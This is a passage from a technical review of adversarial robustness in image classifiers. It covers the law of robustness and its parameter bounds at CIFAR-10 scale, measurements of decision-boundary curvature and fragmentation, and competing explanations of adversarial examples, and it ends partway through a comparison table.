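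$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (s(x_i)-y_i)^2 \le \sigma^2-\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithms. For an exact fit $\varepsilon = \sigma^2$, so the factor in front of the square root is $\sigma$.

The theorem requires the score to change smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters to be no larger than a polynomial in $n$ and $d$. Without a limit on their size, the law fails, because one number with enough digits can store an entire function. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of $2^d/100$ random labels, and its Lipschitz constant is only of order $d^{3/2}$.

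### Isoperimetry and the proof

The remaining condition is on the inputs. A distribution satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if every bounded function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its mean:

$$P\{|g(X)-\mathbb{E}\,g(X)| \ge t\} \le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

Gaussian inputs with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate and inputs spread evenly over a sphere both satisfy this with a constant $c$ that does not depend on $d$. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $c = L = 1$, the function differs from its mean by 0.1 or more for fewer than one input in two million. A smooth function of many independent coordinates is therefore almost constant on typical inputs, so it fits random labels poorly.

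The proof is shortest when every label is a fair coin toss between +1 and −1 and the fit is exact.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from +1 or from −1. By isoperimetry with $t = 1$, it takes the more distant of these two values with probability at most $2\exp(-d/(2cL^2))$.
2. About half of the $n$ examples carry that label, and the function must hit the improbable value on every one of them. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Ignoring constants, the function fits the whole training set with probability at most $\exp(-nd/L^2)$.
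3. Round each parameter to a fine grid. This leaves a finite list of $N$ functions, and every function in the model is close to one on the list. The logarithm of $N$ is about $p$, apart from a factor that grows only logarithmically with the size of the parameters.
4. The probability that at least one function on the list fits is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), which is $N\exp(-nd/L^2) \approx \exp(p - nd/L^2)$. This is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/p$.

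Bubeck and Sellke show that when labels are only partly random, a training error below $\sigma^2$ forces the predictions to correlate with the noise. The same concentration and counting steps then apply to that correlation.

The bound has the best possible order for inputs spread over a sphere. If $n$ is polynomial in $d$, the training inputs are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so one can place a smooth bump on each input, with its label as the height, and use the sum of the bumps as the score. This score fits every label, has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $n$ or $d$, and can be specified with $n(d+1)$ parameters. With fewer parameters, one can project the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions before placing the bumps. The projection brings the inputs closer together, so the bumps become steeper, with a slope of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

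### The bound at CIFAR-10 sizes

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 input dimensions, so $nd$ is 153.6 million. The table gives the bound without constants and logarithms and treats the labels as two-class. The second column is for completely random labels, for which $\sigma = 1$. In the third column, 1 per cent of otherwise certain labels are flipped, so the variance is $4 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$ and $\sigma$ is about 0.2.

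| Parameters | Bound on L, random labels | Bound on L, 1% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (p = n) | 55 | 11 |
| 1 million | 12 | 2.5 |
| 11 million | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| 153.6 million (p = nd) | 1 | 0.2 |

Any score that equals +1 at one input and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because inputs of length 1 are at most 2 apart. Entries below 1 therefore add no restriction. A standard 18-layer network has about 11 million parameters, so with 1 per cent label noise it is large enough that the law imposes no real restriction. The figures are also higher than the bounds Bubeck and Sellke prove. The simplest version of their result, for a finite list of functions, has an explicit constant that makes the bound at least a hundred times smaller, although a more careful proof might improve the constant.

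Even a Lipschitz constant of 3.7 would allow a robust network. Suppose a photograph typically differs from the average image by 0.25 in each of its 3,072 pixel values, which puts it at a distance of about 14. If we scale that distance to 1, a score of size 1 cannot change sign unless the image moves by at least $14/3.7$, or about 3.7 in the original units. This is more than seven times RobustBench's $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, so a shortage of parameters would not explain why a network of this size fails within that limit.

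When the labels are clean, $\sigma$ is zero and the bound disappears, as it should. For example, if two tight clusters are at opposite ends of a unit sphere and every label is correct, a linear score with $d$ parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1 fits any number of examples almost exactly. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that a version of the law holds without noise, but think it would have to take account of how the training algorithm behaves.

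The dimension is uncertain too, since photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension, and make what they call a highly speculative comparison with networks that Madry and colleagues (2018) trained against attacks on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at three million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law would require one to ten million parameters, which is closer to the three million than one parameter per image would be. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of 2021 had 100 million to one billion. The comparison is weak evidence for the law, because the range for the effective dimension is wide enough to fit many outcomes, and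 because Madry and colleagues measured accuracy on new images under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and $\ell_2$ slope. It does agree with repeated findings that increasing network size improves robustness more than ordinary accuracy.

### Bounds without isoperimetry

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop the isoperimetry condition and require only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. The bound falls to order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. This expression equals 1 at $p = n$ and, for CIFAR-10, 0.07 at 11 million parameters. They infer that on the order of $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and point out that models with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

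The weaker bound has to hold for every distribution in the ball, including those that are easiest to fit, so it does not show that fewer parameters are enough for any particular distribution. It also provides little information by itself, for a reason von Berg and colleagues give when explaining why the law needs isoperimetry. For general inputs, the available inequality limits a smooth function more tightly than an arbitrary function with values between −1 and 1 only if $L$ is below 2 divided by the diameter of the input space. For this ball, that threshold is 1. At larger $L$, the argument can rule out a smooth fit only by ruling out every fit.

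Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the slope, of order $n^{1/d}$, that holds however many parameters the model has. With $n$ examples in a $d$-dimensional ball, neighbouring examples can be about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so a function that fits their separate noise needs a slope of about $n^{1/d}$. They call this the curse of big data, because adding examples brings them closer together. For CIFAR-10 the factor is $50{,}000^{1/3072}$, or 1.004, and it would reach 2 only with about $10^{925}$ images. With an effective dimension of ten it would be about 3. The same spacing of training points limited Peng and Yang's result on regression.

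### From the slope of the score to the boundary

A large Lipschitz constant may be a poor guide to the decision boundary. It measures only the steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can interpolate noisy labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. For example, Paleka and Sanyal analysed a patched classifier on a high-dimensional sphere. A score that fits this classifier's wrong labels with spikes of radius 0.0001 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10,000, yet hardly any input lies near a spike. With the squared loss, the scale of the scores also depends on the scale of the labels, whereas classification depends only on the signs of the scores.

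von Berg and colleagues therefore replace the slope with class stability, the average input margin. They consider a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of two-class classifiers and let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate on new data that any of them achieves. $R^*$ can be above zero because the labels are noisy or because the model is misspecified, meaning that no classifier in the set is good enough. If $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is at least $n$, and $n$ and $d$ are large, then with high probability every classifier $f$ whose training error is at least $\varepsilon$ below $R^*$ satisfies

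$$\mathbb{E}[m_f(X)] \lesssim \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{nd}}.$$

Since $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ takes the place of $p$, the cap for CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, is 0.018 at $p = n$, 0.27 at 11 million parameters and 1 at $p = nd$. Under this bound, a small model limits the distance to the boundary itself, which the original law does not establish.

The proof applies isoperimetry to the signed distance to the boundary, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. If the average margin is $S$, the share of inputs with a margin below $S/2$ is at most $2\exp(-dS^2/(8c))$. For $S = 0.27$, $d = 3{,}072$ and $c = 1$, that is about one input in a trillion. Under isoperimetry, then, few inputs have small margins when the average margin is large. A classifier with large margins is also equal to a smooth function almost everywhere, so the counting argument for smooth functions applies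 to it.

The count fails for continuous parameters, because a tiny change in a parameter can change every prediction. von Berg and colleagues give the example of the score $w\tanh(x)$. Moving $w$ from slightly above zero to slightly below it reverses the predicted class at every input except zero, without moving the boundary. Their theorem for continuous parameters therefore caps a different quantity, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio is a lower bound on the average distance to the boundary, which can be much larger. However, a network with $p$ weights, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a finite set with $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ at most $32p\ln 2$, or about $22p$. The stronger theorem for finite sets then applies, with a cap about 4.7 times higher.

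Isoperimetry makes this law much less informative when one distribution covers both classes. Suppose a classifier assigns each class to at least a quarter of the inputs, and again let $d = 3{,}072$ and $c = 1$. The signed distance is positive for a quarter of inputs and not positive for another quarter, so by concentration its mean is within 0.037 of zero, and its average deviation from that mean is at most 0.046. Class stability is therefore below 0.09 for every such classifier, whatever its size and whether or not it has fitted any noise, so the law's cap of 0.27 for 11 million parameters adds nothing. The law is more informative when each class forms its own cluster, so that the inputs follow a mixture of isoperimetric distributions. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers such mixtures, and von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to them.

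### Experiments with wider networks

von Berg and colleagues tested whether class stability grows with model size. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with widths from 128 to 1,024. Training continued until at least 99 per cent of training images were correct, and they repeated each experiment with five random seeds. An eight-layer network of width 128 never reached that level on CIFAR-10 in 400 passes through the data, so they left it out.

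Each test image's margin was estimated as the smallest successful change found by several $\ell_2$ attacks at limits from 0.01 to 2. On CIFAR-10, class stability, the ratio of score to Lipschitz constant, and test accuracy all rose with width and then levelled off. Weight norms did not track accuracy in the same way. Stability also rose with width in MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so the trend does not depend on a continuous score.

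The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception at first, because stability fell as width increased from the smallest sizes. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99 per cent, while the widest needed only two. Training with the usual loss keeps enlarging the margins after the predictions are correct, so the extra passes gave the narrow networks an advantage. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. It also rose at the largest sizes when von Berg and colleagues extended the widths to 16,384.

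These results fit the law but do not test it closely. Widening the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks from 256 to 2,048 raises the number of parameters from about 1.2 million to 36 million and the cap roughly fivefold, but the reported results match the law only in the direction of the trend. The law also applies only if training error is clearly below $R^*$. A wide network may be able to classify more than 99 per cent of new MNIST digits correctly, in which case 99 per cent training accuracy does not meet this condition. The CIFAR-10 networks had a test accuracy of only about 50 per cent, and the lowest error rate of any classifier they could represent is unknown.

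The margin estimates could be too high or too low. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. When no attack succeeded, von Berg and colleagues recorded a distance of 2, which is probably too low. Attacks succeeded on more than 90 per cent of images at every network size, and most failures occurred in the largest networks.

A further experiment used a linear classification task with 784-dimensional Gaussian inputs. At low variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off. At high variance, where isoperimetry holds only with a large $c$, stability fell again in the widest networks. Extra width may therefore help only for some input distributions, though von Berg and colleagues say that confirming this would require testing more widths and more complex data.

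### Error under attack on new inputs

The original law links model size to training error and slope, but users care about errors under attack on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke left the relation between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) approaches it through robust generalisation, the extent to which low error under attack on the training set carries over to new data.

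Their starting point is easiest to see for an exact fit. An attack of size $r$ can change the score by at most $Lr$, so the mean squared error under attack on the training set is at most $L^2r^2$. On new data the error is at least $\sigma^2$ even without an attack. The difference between the two is therefore at least

$$\sigma^2 - L^2r^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and $r = 0.05$, the guaranteed gap is 0.03 for $L = 2$ and 0.0375 for $L = 1$. The smoother function has the larger guaranteed gap because its training error under attack is lower, not because it does worse on new data. Such a gap shows that the model has fitted noise, but it is a poor measure of the model's robustness.

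More and colleagues use the gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and again obtain the order $n^{1/d}$. When they consider only functions with low error under attack, the bound depends on $r$. For a nearly exact fit and a fixed $r$, it levels off at about $\sigma/r$ as the training set grows, instead of increasing with $n^{1/d}$. This change reflects how much the new proof can establish, because Wu and colleagues' theorem still covers these functions, so the functions cannot be any smoother than before. More and colleagues instead interpret it as a change in the order of the Lipschitz constant.

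Neither bound contains the number of parameters. More and colleagues say that including it would require a further assumption such as isoperimetry, so it remains open how model size affects error under attack on new inputs. Their results are purely theoretical and limited to the squared loss. They credit Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) with extending the original law to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses, and suggest a similar extension of their own work.

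### Large models and early stopping

A model with enough parameters for a smooth exact fit will not necessarily learn one. The bumps that show the law to be tight are constructed, not learned, and gradient descent may reach a different fit. Von Berg and colleagues cite Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), who proved that enough parameters produce a smooth fit in networks that stay close to their initial weights, but not in a model that trains only the last layer on random features. Vardi and colleagues' experiments with random labels also suggest that enough parameters do not guarantee a smooth fit, because their widest networks had at least eight times $nd$ parameters and were almost as fragile as the narrowest.

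Training a large network and then compressing it does not avoid the size requirement either. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a large one, and Bubeck and Sellke show that this improves the bound for the small network by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large one.

Stopping training early can keep a small model from becoming steep, because the law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Plain minimisation of the training error encourages training to continue below that level. Bubeck and Sellke point to Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), who found that early stopping helps in adversarial training.

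## Measured boundaries of trained networks

The second premise is that the networks people train in practice have irregular boundaries, and only measurement can test it. Researchers have measured how far boundaries lie from images, how sharply they bend, and how many separate regions they enclose. Networks just large enough to fit noisy labels do have fragmented regions. Most other measurements show large connected regions, with a boundary that is flat in most directions but very close to the images.

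### Computing curvature

Take a point $z$ on the boundary between an image's class $i$ and another class $j$. The difference between the two scores, $F(x) = s_i(x) - s_j(x)$, is zero there. Its gradient $g$ at $z$ is perpendicular to the boundary, and the matrix $H$ of its second derivatives describes how the gradient changes nearby. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 along the boundary. A short step of length $t$ in that direction changes $F$ by about $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2 v^\top H v$, because the gradient has no component along $v$. Returning to the boundary takes a move of about $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2 |v^\top H v|/\|g\|$ along the perpendicular. A circle of radius $R$ departs from its tangent by about $t^2/(2R)$ over the same step, so the curvature in direction $v$, apart from its sign, is one over the radius of the matching circle:

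$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^\top H v}{\|g\|}.$$

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) uses this formula. Dividing by $\|g\|$ cancels any rescaling of the scores. For example, if $F = 4 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, the boundary is a circle of radius 2. On the circle, the gradient has length 4 and the second derivative in the tangent direction is −2, so the curvature is −1/2. Subtracting the scores in the opposite order gives +1/2, so interpreting the sign requires knowing the order of subtraction.

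A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. These are its curvatures along perpendicular directions, including the direction in which it bends most sharply. They are eigenvalues of $PHP/\|g\|$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $P = I - gg^\top/\|g\|^2$ removes the component along the gradient $g$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so $H$ is zero almost everywhere and the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Measuring its curvature requires either estimating $H$ from gradients at nearby points or using a smoother activation.

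Several published formulas differ from this one. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues derive the curvatures by treating the boundary locally as the graph of a function. They test their method on spheres, where every curvature is one divided by the radius, and report that formulas by Poole and colleagues (2016) and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2019) give wrong answers.

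Moosavi-Dezfooli's error is more serious than Poole's. Poole and colleagues' formula is the matrix above, and its only fault on a sphere is an extra zero for the perpendicular direction, which hardly matters among 3,072 values. Moosavi-Dezfooli's printed formula omits the division by $\|g\|^2$ in $P$. On the unit circle defined by $F = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, it gives the correct curvature of 1 and a spurious value of 9. Fawzi and colleagues printed the same incomplete $P$ in 2017, so the sizes of their largest curvatures are unreliable if their code followed the text. Another formula, from 2018, omits the division by $\|g\|$, so its result depends on the scale of the scores. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier calculations may have been correct for the cases they covered.

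### Two-dimensional pictures

Most pictures of decision boundaries are slices, made by choosing a plane through an image and colouring each point by its predicted class. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) shows slices of one network near one image in which the boundary is sharply curved, flat or far away, depending on the plane. If the plane's directions are random, a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions typically appears about 39 times further away than it is, because the plane captures only about $\sqrt{2/3072}$, or 2.6 per cent, of the length of the perpendicular from the image to the boundary.

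The number of regions visible in a slice can also be wrong. A plane may cut a bent region twice and show two patches that join outside the plane, or it may miss a thin region. Projections, which flatten the whole space onto a plane, are even less faithful because distant points can land on the same spot.

How complex a network's decision regions look can depend on the images used to plot them. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plotted decision regions on planes that each passed through three training images, and found detailed regions. When they shuffled the images' pixels first, the planes showed only a few smooth regions.

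### Connected regions and a few curved directions

Fawzi and colleagues asked whether a network's region for a class is one piece or many. To join two points with the same predicted class, their algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves the midpoint by the smallest change that restores the class, then repeats the procedure on each half. They applied it to CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs of points in each of three settings:

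- two validation images with the same predicted class;
- a validation image and an image of another class, perturbed until the network gave it the first image's class;
- a validation image and random noise, perturbed in the same way.

The algorithm found a path every time. The second setting is the most direct test for islands because it starts from adversarial examples. If these lay in isolated regions, no path within the predicted class could connect them to ordinary images of that class. However, the algorithm checks only sample points along each path, so it could miss a thin strip of another class.

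The decision regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images from one region stayed inside it about 80 per cent of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually fell outside it. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for correctly classified test images of ships. The straight line between two images stayed in the ship class for 89 per cent of pairs, and every pair was connected by a chain of lines that stayed in the class.

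Connectedness may partly reflect a network's design. *Topological properties of basins of attraction and expressiveness* (2020) proves that every region is connected if no layer is wider than the one before, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation is continuous, increasing and able to take any real value. The theorem does not cover most image classifiers because they use ReLU, which is never negative.

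*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) concerns simple connectedness, a stronger property than connectedness. A region is simply connected if it is connected and any closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. In three or more dimensions, a loop can move around a ball-shaped hole as it shrinks, so a "cat" region full of small round "dog" islands could still be simply connected.

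Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN. They found the closest boundary point to each of 1,000 validation images, computed the principal curvatures there, and averaged them across images. Most were close to zero, and a few were strongly positive or negative. They then collected the most curved directions of the boundary near 100 training images and found that the boundary near unseen images also curved sharply along many of these directions.

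The first 200 of these shared directions contained a disproportionate part of adversarial perturbations. A random vector should have $\sqrt{200/3072}$, or about 0.26, of its length in a 200-dimensional subspace, and Fawzi and colleagues measured 0.25. The figure for adversarial perturbations was 0.64 in LeNet and 0.60 in NiN, while for the difference between two images it was only about 0.1. LeNet also tolerated much less random noise inside this subspace than outside it. Curved directions and vulnerable directions therefore overlap, although well over half of a typical adversarial perturbation's squared length lies outside the subspace.

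Fawzi and colleagues found that the decision boundary's average curvature near ordinary images was negative. A minimal attack moves an image just across the boundary, where the curvature measured from the image's side becomes positive. In LeNet and NiN, this sign distinguished original from attacked images in 93 to 97 per cent of cases. A detector based on the same idea worked on three ImageNet networks, which suggests that the asymmetry is not confined to small images. The detector became less accurate with larger perturbations.

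### Fifty directions around each image

Finding the closest point on the boundary gives little information about the boundary in other directions. Paiton and colleagues therefore searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all correctly classified by the networks they compared. For each image, they first looked for the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changed the prediction. They then repeatedly looked for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They found 50 directions for every image.

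The main comparison was between two 50-layer networks of the same design, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. Their accuracies on unaltered images were 95.25 and 90.83 per cent respectively. The table converts the reported accuracies under perturbation into the number of images out of 100 that lay within a given distance of the decision boundary.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
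|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A distance of 0.25 is equivalent to changing each pixel value by about one brightness step. After ordinary training, 89 of the 100 images were within this distance of the boundary even in the tenth direction. For this network, perturbations became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction.

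One flat boundary cannot easily explain these distances. If a flat boundary is at distance $m$ and the distances to it along perpendicular directions are $d_1, d_2, \dots$, then

$$\sum_k \Big(\frac{m}{d_k}\Big)^2 \le 1.$$

If all ten distances are at most 0.25, then $m$ is at most $0.25/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.079. But the first distance was above 0.1 for 54 images, so at least 43 images had both a first distance above 0.1 and a tenth distance within 0.25. Unless the search overestimated the shortest distance by more than a quarter, the boundary around those images either bends or has several faces, perhaps bordering different classes.

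Paiton and colleagues also checked the space between the directions they found. In subspaces of increasing dimension, they drew 100 random directions and located the boundary along each. The distance to the boundary rose smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, and it varied little between the axes. They conclude that the boundary is close throughout large continuous subspaces, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated or come from sharp protrusions.

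The random directions are weaker evidence than the axes. Paiton and colleagues discarded directions in which the boundary lay outside the legal pixel range, and kept as few as 40 per cent for the ordinary network. This could remove the directions with the most distant boundaries. On MNIST, about 90 per cent of directions in six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network failed the pixel-range check. The search also found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions for over 95 per cent of MNIST images.

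Paiton and colleagues show a different fault in two earlier methods of estimating how many dimensions adversarial examples occupy. Both methods construct perpendicular directions and then clip the altered pixels to the legal range, which changes the angles between the directions. On 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

### Curvature and adversarial training

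Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images, in ten directions each, using networks with the smooth ELU activation. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary bent one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It curved more strongly within the subspaces found by the search than in random subspaces, and more strongly at the crossings found by attacks than at crossings between two test images.

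With ordinary training, the average curvature of the decision boundary near images tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, this means the boundary bows outward from the image. The earlier result cannot confirm that direction, because Fawzi and colleagues subtract the scores in one order in their definition and in the opposite order in their detection algorithm.

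Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant. In the table, the typical first distance rises from just over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. The flattening was strongest near the images and in the directions that attacks use, and much weaker in random subspaces. Tests of training penalties on curvature could therefore miss most of the change if they measure only random directions.

After adversarial training, the classes found near an image also became more varied for eight of the ten original classes. In a larger, 70-layer network, the same was true for only six, so this effect is less certain than the changes in distance and curvature.

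Training method affected the boundary far more than architecture did. With ordinary training, the 50-layer and 70-layer networks had similar boundary distances and broadly similar curvature profiles. But the curvature check on the larger network used only ten images and eight directions, and each CIFAR-10 result comes from a single training run. On MNIST, five runs gave consistent distances. Because adversarial training changed distance and curvature together, the comparison does not show whether flattening the boundary moved it farther from the images.

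### Fragmentation near the interpolation threshold

The clearest evidence of irregular regions comes from networks trained on noisy labels. Somepalli and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the labels wrong, varying the width from 1 to the standard 64. They trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data. Test error was highest at a width of about 10, near the interpolation threshold, where a network is first large enough to fit almost all the training labels.

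Fragmentation was measured as the number of connected regions in a plane through three training images, averaged over 1,000 planes. With noisy labels, the count rose to a sharp peak near the interpolation threshold and fell again in wider networks. With clean labels, it had a smaller peak at a width of about 7. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random initial weights had noticeably different regions, whereas very narrow and very wide networks were more consistent.

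Memorising wrong labels does not require this much fragmentation, because the wider networks fitted almost all of them with fewer regions. In the pictures, a mislabelled image lay just inside a region of its wrong class at width 10, but near the middle of a larger, smoother region at width 64. As width increased from 10, the typical distance to the boundary grew for mislabelled images too, as measured in ten random directions from each of 5,000 images.

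Test error fell while these wrong regions grew, so Somepalli and colleagues attribute the error peak mainly to unnecessary fragments rather than to the regions needed to fit wrong labels. Adversarial risk need not fall with test error, since a larger wrong region may be within reach of more inputs. The training method may also have helped enlarge the regions. Each pass used randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, so a network had to learn a wrong label for shifted copies as well as the original.

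### Islands or a smooth boundary nearby

Near the interpolation threshold, the extra regions in Somepalli and colleagues' planes look like islands, although some may connect outside the plane. The regions around mislabelled images in wider networks are also consistent with the island account, but they are smoother and larger than the spikes of a patched classifier. Most networks in use are well past the threshold. Li and colleagues found few regions between training images, which is further evidence that such networks do not split the space between images into many pieces.

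The paths that Fawzi and colleagues found and the distances that Paiton and colleagues measured do not fit well with small round islands. A round island has curvature of the same sign in every direction, and smaller islands have stronger curvature, but the measured boundaries had curvatures of both signs. A small island also occupies only a narrow cone of directions from the image. A round region would need a radius about 17 times its distance from the image for even 1 per cent of random directions in a 50-dimensional subspace to hit it, and a region that large would look almost flat from the image. Fifty such regions would cover at most half of all directions, and Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within the legal range in at least 40 per cent of directions.

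Attacks restricted to part of an image also suggest that the nearby boundary is smooth. If the boundary is flat, an attack that can change only a randomly chosen share $q$ of the pixel values needs a perturbation limit $1/\sqrt{q}$ times as large in the $\ell_2$ norm and $1/q$ times as large in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For $q = 1/4$, the limits are two and four times as large. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) finds that the success of projected gradient descent follows this linear pattern. The paper's tests include a 50-layer ImageNet network, which is useful evidence that the pattern extends from small CIFAR-10 images to larger photographs.

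The measurements do not rule out thin sheets of the wrong class. Seen from an image, a wide sheet looks like any other smooth boundary, and Paleka and Sanyal found such sheets beside the data in their small network. Paiton and colleagues measured where a direction crossed the boundary but not how far the region beyond it extended. They located crossings in random directions by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval between a correctly classified point and a misclassified one. If a direction passes through a thin wrong region and later enters a larger one, the search can miss the thin region and report the boundary of the larger one.

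Because the search is greedy, each new direction also depends on the earlier ones, so the boundary could be closer overall along a different set of 50 directions. The distances in the table are upper bounds, as with any attack. Paiton and colleagues did not test mislabelled training images, where the island account's prediction is clearest. Somepalli and colleagues measured around such images, but only in random directions, which reveal little about the shortest distance to the boundary.

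## Whether irregular boundaries explain adversarial examples

An irregular boundary can make a classifier vulnerable, but so can a flat one that runs too close to the data. The third premise is that irregularity is the cause in trained networks. Several rival explanations involve other causes, and they differ on whether an attack on one network should fool another and whether a smoother boundary would help.

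### The competing explanations

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets that have extremely low probability but occur near almost every input. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier that gives the correct sign of every irrational number and the wrong sign of every rational one. A number drawn at random from an interval is almost certainly irrational, so the test error is zero, but there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every input. The suggestion does not explain why a network would learn such a rule. Memorising wrong labels could be one reason, but most training labels are correct.

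Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks behave too much like linear functions. If an adversary changes each of $n$ pixels by $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score, a linear score rises by $\varepsilon n$ times the average absolute weight, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin object that the score also grows with $n$. They enlarged MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent, and fooling either one on 99 per cent of test images took a change of about 0.16 per pixel.

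Their other counterexample uses images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an adversary has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, which anyone would notice. So linearity and many pixels are not enough to cause adversarial examples. The enlargement test is weaker evidence against the linear explanation than it looks, because enlarging an image adds pixels without adding independent evidence about the digit. A linear classifier can be very fragile when thousands of weak coordinates contribute to the score, as in the two-point example with the largest $\ell_2$ margin.

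Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise because the boundary is tilted. Photographs fill only a thin part of the input space, and a boundary can separate the classes there while tilting so far that it lies close to the data. Suppose two classes are centred at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$ with almost no spread in $x_1$, and a second coordinate $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.01 in both. The boundary $x_1 = 0$ is 1 away from the centres. The tilted boundary $x_1 + 20x_2 = 0$ misclassifies fewer than one input in three million, but it is only $1/\sqrt{401}$, or about 0.05, away from them. Tilting barely reduces accuracy because the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. When Tanay and Griffin varied the regularisation of linear classifiers, strong regularisation kept the boundary close to the one halfway between the class averages, and weak regularisation let it tilt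 to fit the training data more closely.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to fragile features, which are patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary photographs but that a small perturbation can add or remove. On this view, the network relies on real evidence that people don't use, and the boundary may not be irregular at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) re-examine this theory in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

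Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the large regions of input space that contain no training data. If a network has many spare parameters, its boundary can lie almost anywhere in those regions without reducing accuracy, including near the data.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive a limit on robustness that applies whatever the classifier learns. They assume that a smooth function turns a vector of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers into an image. If a classifier divides these vectors into two equally probable classes, at least 68 per cent of them lie within a distance of 1 from the boundary and at least 95 per cent within 2, whatever the shape of the boundary. A typical vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a distance of 2 is a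 fifth of that length for $d = 100$ and a fiftieth for $d = 10{,}000$. If the function is smooth enough, the corresponding change to the image is also small.

The table gives rough predictions, most of which are inferences from the explanations and not claims that their proponents made.

| Explanation | Should attacks transfer to other networks? | Would a smoother boundary help? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pockets | Only if the networks form the same pockets | Yes |
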